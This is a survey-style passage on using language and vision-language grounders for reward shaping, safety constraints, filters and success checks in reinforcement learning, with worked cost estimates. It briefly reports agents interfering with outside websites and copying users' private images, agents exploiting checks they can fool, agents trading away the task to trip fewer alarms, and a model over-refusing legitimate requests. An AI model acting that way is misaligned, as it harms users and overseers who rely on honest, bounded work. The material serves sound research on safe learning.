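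Shaping can also upset the balance between a task and a safety rule. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trained agents to reach coloured areas of a grid without breaking a rule about the order of events. It applied potential-based shaping to the cost of breaking the rule, with a potential calculated from the rule. One learner settled on a worse policy. Another, which subtracted a weighted cost from its reward, stayed safe but stopped collecting reward. A different potential, based on how quickly the agent could return to the rule's starting condition, improved both learners. As published, this second potential is infinite when the agent breaks the rule, which the invariance theorem does not allow. The comparison therefore shows how much the choice of potential matters but does not test the theorem.

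*Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that performance fell when agents received both rewards for partial progress and potential-based shaping. The paper suggests that shaping may have rewarded steps that broke the task's rules, but it does not isolate that cause. PBIM's failure in Montezuma's Revenge has a clearer explanation. Forbes and colleagues found that the huge penalty at the end of each episode almost immediately made the agent's choice of actions nearly fixed, which prevented it from exploring.

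### Accidents outside a simulator

When a simulated agent falls into lava thousands of times, the only loss is computing time. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) warns that unrestricted exploration on physical equipment can injure people and damage property. Training in a simulator avoids this, but according to the paper, accurate simulators are rarely available for robots and self-driving cars.

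An agent can take many unsafe steps during ordinary reinforcement learning even when the reward is right. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), an agent trained on the environment's hand-written reward spent roughly 50,000 steps on grass, which counted as unsafe, before reaching the highest possible average return. It still crossed the grass after training, because its reward did not put avoiding grass first. Agents trained with the paper's alternative methods took no unsafe steps during training, because they trained entirely inside a learned simulator.

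A safety controller can reduce accidents without eliminating them. *SafeExplorer* (2026) lets a recovery controller take over when a simulated robot is about to fall. With a controller that caught 97% of such cases, the robot still fell an average of 9,634 times during training. A shaping potential based on a misread instruction would add to that number if it lengthened training or drew the robot towards unstable positions.

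A delay of a few hundred episodes would be tolerable on a small, inexpensive robot that is easy to repair, but not on a large arm working beside people. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a small four-legged robot that learned to walk from scratch in about an hour, without a simulator. Designed for the heavy wear that exploration causes, it has 3D-printed parts that are easy to replace, and its components cost about $2,200 in total.

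Software agents can also do harm during training. Financial Express' *OpenAI pauses AI model training second time in 3 months* reports that OpenAI stopped training its latest models after its agents interfered with outside websites and copied users' private images.

### From distances to language

The potentials in the crossing experiments measured distances on a map, and the agents received no instructions, so the death rates and failure counts can't be used to predict those a vision-language model would cause. The mechanism applies to any grounder whose scores serve as a potential, but the direction of its effect depends on the sign of the scores.

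LEARN's potential and cosine similarity can both be negative. If the agent ends the episode by breaking something, it then receives a positive shaping reward whenever the preceding state had a negative score, which is when it seems to be doing badly. The potential that Müller and Kudenko built from VLM labels is positive in every non-terminal state, so ending an episode always gives a negative shaping reward, which discourages fatal steps.

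Positive potentials can also penalise slow progress. With γ = 0.99 and a current potential of 0.9, a step that raises the potential by less than about 0.009 earns a negative shaping reward. A grounder whose scores barely change between camera frames could therefore discourage the right movement, even if it ranked every frame correctly.

A positive potential does not prevent accidents caused by misgrounding. Suppose the instruction is "go to the red carpet" and the grounder gives high scores to any view that contains a lot of red. The cells beside the lava have high potentials, so the agent earns shaping reward for walking up to the edge, where one exploratory step is fatal. The agent loses that reward when it steps into the lava, so the potentials cancel as the theorem requires, but too late to prevent the accident.

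## How far to trust an imperfect grounder where safety matters

Using language only for shaping is safe only if the base reward is right, but designers often turn to language because they have no base reward. If they then use it only for shaping, they have to trust whoever writes the missing reward instead of trusting the grounder.

### Trusting the base reward instead

Policy invariance prevents a bad grounder from corrupting the goal, but it also prevents a good one from correcting mistakes in the base reward. Suppose the designer's success check tests only whether the gripper is holding a cup. Either cup then earns a reward of 1, so the return is 0.9 for the orange path and 0.81 for the red path. Even if a flawless grounder gave high potentials to the states on the way to the red cup, the best policy would still fetch the orange one. If that grounder supplied the whole reward instead,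 the best policy would fetch the red cup.

People do write rewards that fail. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) imagines an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, and her terrain classifier was never trained on it. When the robot meets lava, the classifier returns a meaningless label, the reward for that label is arbitrary, and the robot may drive in.

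Safety rules raise the same difficulty. *From Text to Trajectory* (2024) points out that the usual algorithms for safe reinforcement learning need a person to specify a cost function or limit, which is missing when the rules exist only as sentences. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) add in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* that to write a cost function for harmful objects, the designer has to know every one in the environment.

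A sparse success check is arguably easier to verify than a full reading of an instruction, because it has to be right only about whether the task is done. A grounder that gives reward at every step has to be right about every state the agent can reach. The check can also work without language or images. For example, the designer could put an electronic tag in the base of the red cup and a tag reader in the tray where the robot delivers it. A person links the words "red cup" to that tag once, and anyone can confirm the link. The camera-based grounder then only guides the robot towards the tray.

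Such a check is also easier to test. If it makes no mistakes in n independent trials, the designer can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 trials and 0.1% for 3,000. The trials have to resemble the outcomes the trained agent will produce, including any that fool the check. Few outcomes will fool a tag reader, but many more may fool a VLM that answers yes or no about a photograph.

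The reply holds when the final state shows whether the task succeeded, a sensor or person can measure that state without the grounder, the agent cannot tamper with the measurement, and nothing else that matters happens along the way. Putting a lid on a pot nearly meets these conditions. "Tidy the room" does not, because many different results could count as tidy. "Bring the coffee without waking the baby" does not either, because success also depends on what happens before the coffee arrives. For tasks like these, a person may have to judge each attempt. At ten seconds per attempt, judging 10,000 attempts would take about 28 hours, which may be practical for one important task but not for every instruction a household robot receives.

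### Comparing the expected costs

A rough calculation with invented figures shows when the extra work is worthwhile. It measures losses in units of true return and counts each training episode as a loss of 1.

| | Shaping signal | Language-defined objective |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a misreading | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Loss if it happens | 1,000 extra training episodes at 1 each | 0.81 in each of 100,000 deployed episodes |
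| Expected cost | 100 | 8,100 |

Which loss is larger depends on the length of deployment, since the probability of a misreading multiplies both. With fewer than about 1,235 deployed episodes, the loss from the wrong objective is smaller than the loss from wasted training. A designer whose robot will do a job a few hundred times might therefore reasonably use the grounder's score as the reward.

The figure of 8,100 also depends on nobody noticing the mistake. An agent with a wrong goal repeats its error, so one look at the tray could reveal the orange cup. If somebody checks after every 1,000 episodes and fixes the problem at once, the expected loss falls to 81. Inspection works less well for a misreading that matters only in unusual circumstances, such as in a kitchen that contains an orange cup, because most checks would find nothing wrong.

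The probability of a misreading matters to the choice once the designer counts B, the cost of writing and testing the base reward. Shaping is cheaper when 100 + B is less than 8,100, so the designer should be willing to spend up to 8,000 on the base reward. With a better grounder that misreads only one instruction in a hundred, the expected costs fall to 10 for shaping and 810 for language as the objective, and the limit on that spending falls to 800.

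Accidents in training can reverse the order. Suppose a misled shaped agent has 50 accidents during its 1,000 extra episodes, while an agent with the wrong objective has only 10, because no true reward contradicts the grounder and training ends sooner. If each accident costs C, the expected costs become

shaping: 0.1 × (1,000 + 50C) = 100 + 5C

objective: 0.1 × (81,000 + 10C) = 8,100 + C

Shaping is now the more expensive choice if C exceeds 2,000. If a training episode costs a dollar, a broken robot arm could easily cost $2,000. The deaths in the lava-crossing experiments suggest that shaping can cause additional accidents even when the potential is accurate.

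The calculation so far leaves out accidents after training. If the agent with the wrong objective also has an accident in a share q of its deployed episodes, its expected cost rises by 10,000qC. At q = 0.0004, or one accident in 2,500 episodes, this adds 4C, and shaping again has the lower expected cost for any value of C. Shaping therefore has the higher expected cost only when C is large and accidents happen mainly during learning.

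When one accident could kill somebody, an average over many episodes is a poor basis for deciding how far to trust the grounder. In such cases, designers usually set a separate limit on harm, and they may express that limit in language too.

### When language sets a safety constraint

In *constrained* reinforcement learning, the agent maximises its return while keeping a separate total, the cost, below a budget H. The reward defines the task and the cost measures violations of safety rules. If a grounder computes the cost from a written rule and misses a hazard, the agent can do harm even when the reward is correct. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a cleaning robot that must not knock over the television, even if the television stands on the most efficient route. The reward favours that route, so only the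 constraint keeps the robot off it.

Their benchmark, HazardWorld, tests agents on rules of this kind. In the grid version, an agent collects a ball, a box and a key while obeying a rule about lava, water or grass. Crowd workers wrote 984 such rules. Some limit how often the agent may step on a kind of square, some set a minimum distance, and some apply only after an event. For example, a rule may ban the agent from walking on water after it has walked on grass.

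Yang and colleagues' agent has an interpreter that marks the forbidden squares in view and predicts how many violations the rule allows. The interpreter learns first, from random exploration labelled with true violations, and the policy then learns from the interpreter's penalties. The team separated the two stages because they saw in their experiments that training both at once can optimise the policy against inaccurate readings. At test time, the rewards and the wording of the rules change and the environment no longer signals violations, so the agent's only information about the rule comes from the interpreter. The agent earned up to 11 times as much reward as existing methods and reduced violations by a factor of up to 1.8, but the team considers the benchmark far from solved.

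Lou and colleagues also trained their agent without access to the true violations. GPT-3.5 shortens the rule, and a smaller language model turns the rule and a written description of the agent's situation into vectors. If the cosine similarity of the two vectors exceeds a threshold, the system counts a violation. Training the smaller model on pairs of rules raised the share of real violations it detected from 86.6% to 98.0%.

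Without the shortening step, on a map filled with lava except for one winding path, the agent broke the rule 6.8 times per episode instead of 3.2. It earned about the same reward, so the reward gave no sign that it was stepping into lava twice as often. Even 3.2 violations per episode would be unacceptable for a physical robot. The task was also easier than it would be with a camera, because a program wrote the descriptions from templates.

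### How detector errors change the budget

A common way to enforce a budget is to maximise return minus α times the measured cost, and to raise the penalty weight α whenever the measured cost exceeds H. Suppose the grounder flags a hazardous step with probability d and a safe step with probability f. In an episode of T steps, of which c are hazardous, the measured cost averages dc + f(T − c). If d is larger than f, keeping this below H means keeping the true number of hazardous steps below

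c ≤ (H − fT) / (d − f).

Suppose an agent is allowed 5 hazardous steps (H) in 100 (T). If the grounder detects 90% of hazardous steps (d = 0.9) and raises no false alarms, the agent may take 5.6 on average. A false-alarm rate of 2% lowers that limit to 3.4, which makes the agent more cautious than the designer asked. This fits the results of Lou and colleagues, whose agent was safer on some tasks than agents trained on the true cost. They suggest that the grounder had flagged risky but permitted actions.

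At a false-alarm rate of 6%, however, the limit is negative, so even a perfectly safe agent exceeds the measured budget. The penalty weight keeps rising, and the agent gives up more and more of the task to trigger fewer alarms.

*Safety as a Budget* (2026) reports a similar failure in a vision-language model that learns which requests to refuse. Training set one limit, or budget, on helping with harmful requests and another on refusing legitimate ones. A biased scorer overstated the rate of unnecessary refusals by 16 percentage points, so the penalty on refusals kept climbing even though the true rate was 2%. This weakened the protection against harm, and the trained model still helped with 7.6% of harmful requests, compared with 8.9% without any budgets.

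The formula assumes that the grounder's errors are random. If the grounder never recognises one kind of hazard, such as a wet floor that looks like polished tile, the agent can cross it on every step without registering a violation. No choice of H or α limits that harm, and neither does a budget of zero.

### Safer behaviour without seeing the hazard

Fewer accidents do not prove that a grounder recognises danger. In *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) studied a score that compares a camera image from a simulated racing car with four captions describing safe driving and four describing danger. They applied the score to recordings of agents that had never received it. It began to fall about twenty steps before a collision, so it appeared to predict the crash.

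But the drop averaged 1.37 standard deviations when hazards were far away and only 0.34, not distinguishable from zero, when they were near. Negating the safe captions barely changed the result, while captions about unrelated scenes reversed it. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the score mainly measures how closely the picture resembles a racing car on a track. A car can swing out of line before any obstacle comes into view, which makes the picture match the captions less closely. The warning was weak or absent in footage of the same drives from other cameras.

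They then trained agents in another driving simulator, using the score to scale a bonus. Replacing the score with a constant made no detectable difference to the rate of catastrophes. Agents given the constant had fewer catastrophes than agents with no vision-language signal, although the reduction was smaller than the experiment could reliably detect. A designer who looked only at accident rates could have credited the grounder with a skill that the result didn't require. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) also found fewer catastrophes under some conditions, but no evidence of anticipation. It adds that an agent can lower its cost by making less progress.

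### Safety filters that act after training

A safety filter checks each action while the robot works and replaces those that look dangerous. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, built one that takes its safety rule in words. It uses a function h(s) that is negative in states that break the rule. The safety value of a state is

V(s) = min{h(s), max over actions of V(s')},

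which is the worst value of h that the robot will meet from then on if it acts as safely as possible. A state has a negative value if the robot can no longer avoid breaking the rule. The filter estimates this value for each proposed action and substitutes another action if the estimate is too low.

An error in h therefore also affects earlier states. If h is positive for a spilled cup, the filter treats the states leading to the spill as safe too and never intervenes. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven VLMs as possible sources of h, because spills and toppled objects are hard to define by distance alone. Their filters reduced violations and partly generalized to rules absent from training. *ShieldVLA* (2026) uses the same kind of safety value but avoids free-form VLM judgments, which it describes as too noisy and inconsistent for stable training.

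### When language is evidence about the task

An agent can also treat an instruction as evidence about what the speaker wants, and combine it with other evidence. Suppose the grounder gives odds of 9 to 1 that "the red cup" means the cup that is in fact orange. The user gives a thumbs-up 75% of the time after the intended cup and 25% of the time after any other, so each thumbs-up for the red cup is three times as likely if red was the intended one. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio:

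9 : 1 → 9 : 3 → 9 : 9

After two such observations the odds are even, and a third makes them 3 to 1 in favour of red. If the grounder's odds had started at 99 to 1 against red, it would have taken five observations to make red more likely. If they had started at 1 to 0, which is certainty, no evidence could have changed them. When language defines the objective, the agent in effect treats the grounder's reading as certain, because it receives nothing that could count against that reading.

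The observations also have to be independent. If the grounder's camera makes orange look red, a second picture from the same camera adds almost no information, so multiplying by three a second time would overstate the evidence.

*Language and Experience* (2025) applies this rule to agents that learn video games from play and from other players' advice. For a theory T about the game's rules and rewards, experience E and advice L,

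P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T).

The middle factor is the probability that a speaker who believed T would have given that advice. Advice can therefore make a theory more plausible without making it certain, and experience that contradicts the theory lowers its probability again.

### Inferring preferences from what people ask for

Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, studied a flight-booking game in which an assistant learns a customer's preferences over several rounds. A customer who asks for "the JetBlue flight" identifies one flight and also hints at why they want it. If that flight is expensive, the choice alone might suggest that the customer likes expensive flights, while the wording suggests that they like JetBlue. They therefore model people as choosing words partly to identify an option and partly to describe their preferences,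 and the model updates its estimate of the reward after each request.

The researchers tested the estimates on new sets of three flights, where random guessing would be right a third of the time. The model chose the customer's best flight in 59.1% of sets. A version that learned only from the flight each request referred to scored 52.8%, and one that learned only from descriptions of preferences scored 57.8%.

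The part of the model that matches a request to a flight was right 74% of the time, and its errors made the inferred preferences less accurate. When the researchers skipped every round in which it had chosen the wrong flight, the full model's lead over the description-only version after six requests grew by about four percentage points. Treating language as evidence limits the effect of any one misreading, but if the same grounder interprets all the evidence, its regular mistakes accumulate.

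Adding a different kind of evidence, such as demonstrations, helps more reliably. *Masked IRL* (2025) combines demonstrations with instructions. A demonstration fits many possible rewards, and the instruction helps narrow them down by indicating which features matter. On simulated and real robot arms, the method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than earlier methods that also used language.

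In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a language model wrote a reward function, the researchers froze it, and the agent learned a correction from preferences between its attempts. On robot-arm tasks, the written reward was the best of three starting points. On a walking task, it penalised speeds above 1 metre per second and in effect rewarded standing still. The correction had to cancel this error before it could teach the agent anything useful, and learning was slower than with a crude reward for keeping the torso upright. Because the preferences could correct the misreading, it only delayed learning, much as a misreading does in shaping.

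### Reading a reward in the light of where it was tested

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat even a reward written as a formula as an observation about what the designer wants. Their method, *inverse reward design*, assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment where they tested them. For the reward the designer wrote and a possible true reward,

P(true | written, test environment) ∝ P(written | true, test environment) × P(true).

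Suppose the designer tested the cup grounder in a room with a red cup and a green plate. In that room, the robot would have behaved the same whether the true reward for an orange cup was 1, 0 or −1, so the test gives no evidence about that reward. An agent that uses inverse reward design therefore treats all three values as possible, even if the grounder gives the orange cup a perfect score. It then plans for the worst case. The orange path could return as little as −0.9, and the red path returns 0.81 in all three cases, so the agent fetches the red cup.

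In a simulated grid, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trained agents on maps of dirt and grass and tested them on maps where 5% of the squares were lava. Agents that followed the written reward literally often crossed the lava, while agents that planned for the worst case mostly avoided it. Planning for the worst case worked less well when the reward relied on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target. That version is the closest to misgrounding. An agent that sees only the label "red cup" cannot tell that it has met something the designer never tested.

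Planning for the worst case also makes the agent avoid good surprises, such as the paper's example of a giant pot of gold. The method needs a set of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one, because evidence can't raise the probability of a reward that the prior rules out. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) restates the assumption that the written reward worked well in the training environment. A designer who uses a downloaded VLM as a reward without testing it has not met that assumption.

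### High thresholds

When language defines the objective, a designer can give reward only for high scores, as BiMI does with its bonuses. This helps if wrong outcomes tend to score lower than right ones. Suppose the red cup is the correct one, with scores spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.9, while the orange cup's scores are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.8. A threshold of 0.8 rejects every orange cup and still accepts a third of the red ones. If the ranges were swapped, the same threshold would reject every red cup and accept a third of the orange ones.

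A threshold of 0.8 removed most false successes in VLAW, but in the drawer task that Luo and colleagues studied, Robometer's published threshold accepted a larger share of wrong-drawer episodes than of real successes. A designer can find out whether a threshold filters out false successes only by testing the grounder on the specific confusion that would do harm. For a safety constraint, the cautious choice is to lower the threshold rather than raise it. Lou and colleagues count a violation when the similarity exceeds their threshold, so a lower threshold catches more hazards but causes more false alarms.

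### Independent success checks

Requiring a second check to agree with the grounder can block reward that the grounder would have given by mistake. If each accepts 10% of wrong outcomes and their errors are independent, both accept only 1%. If they make the same mistakes, the second check doesn't help. Requiring agreement also loses some correct outcomes. If each accepts 90% of them, again with independent errors, both accept only 81%.

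Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a version of this with two terrain sensors. The sensors agreed on every training map, but on the test maps one sensor classified some squares as grass and the other classified them as the target. An agent that followed the written reward went to these squares when they were closer. The worst-case planner went to a target that both sensors recognised. The simulated sensors were simple and had different faults, whereas two VLMs trained on similar pictures may well share a weakness, such as the insensitivity to negation that researchers have found in many VLMs. It would be better to pair a camera with a tag reader or a scale under the tray.

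The designer can also keep the second check out of the reward and use it only for inspection, so that the agent has no incentive to find outcomes that fool the check. If half of the rewarded episodes are wrong, ten random inspections will almost certainly reveal the problem. If only 1% are wrong, the designer needs about 300 inspections for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

### Asking questions and accepting corrections

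Asking the user is worthwhile when one answer covers many episodes. In the invented comparison, a question that reduced the probability of a misreading from 0.1 to 0.01 would save 7,290, so it would almost always be worth asking. But if every episode came with a new instruction, the same question would save only about 0.07 each time, and users would soon tire of answering.

The agent also has to recognise when to ask. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes using inverse reward design to identify states where the true reward is uncertain and asking the user about them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such questions to be essential, but they did not test them in their 2017 paper. If the agent relied on the grounder's own confidence to decide when to ask, it would not ask about an instruction the grounder had confidently misread.

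A user can correct an agent that has not noticed its mistake. In *Language-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning to Solve Misunderstandings with Action Corrections*, Röder and Eppe (2022) trained a simulated robot arm to respond when an instructor interrupts with a correction such as "No, sorry, I mean the green cube". The program adds the correction to the original instruction, and the agent has to work out what has changed and what still applies. Half of the training episodes contained a correction.

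The agents learned to reach for or push the right object, though pushing with three objects on the table took millions of steps. Corrections that used a negation, such as "not the red one", were slightly harder to learn. With only two objects, the agent could succeed by switching to the other object whenever a correction arrived, so success in that setting is weak evidence that it understood the words.

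The evidence is also thin in other ways. Röder and Eppe ran three seeds and left out the tasks that were too hard for their agent. Their instructor was a program that knew the identity and position of every object and interrupted as soon as the robot touched the wrong one. During training, the agent also received a true reward for completing the corrected instruction, so the study doesn't show that corrections can replace a base reward. And a correction comes after the robot has begun to act, which is early enough if it has chosen the wrong cube but may be too late if it is handling a cup of hot coffee.

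### Tracing a deployed failure to a misreading

The evidence that misgrounding causes failures comes from studies using simulators, recordings and laboratory robots. None of these studies documents a deployed agent that caused harm because it linked a clear instruction to the wrong states. They don't establish how often this happens in practice, so the probability of 0.1 in the cost comparison has no empirical basis.

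Attributing a deployed robot's failure to misgrounding would be difficult even with a full account of the accident. Röder and Eppe distinguish three kinds of misunderstanding: the instruction may be ambiguous, the robot may mistake one object for another, or the operator may name the wrong object by accident. All three leave the robot holding the wrong object, and so could a fault in its movement control. Investigators would need the exact instruction, the images the grounder received and the scores it returned. They would also have to show that correcting the scores changes the robot's behaviour. Luo and colleagues could do this in their simulated drawer task, but after an accident in a home, investigators may have only the operator's recollection of the instruction and the physical damage.
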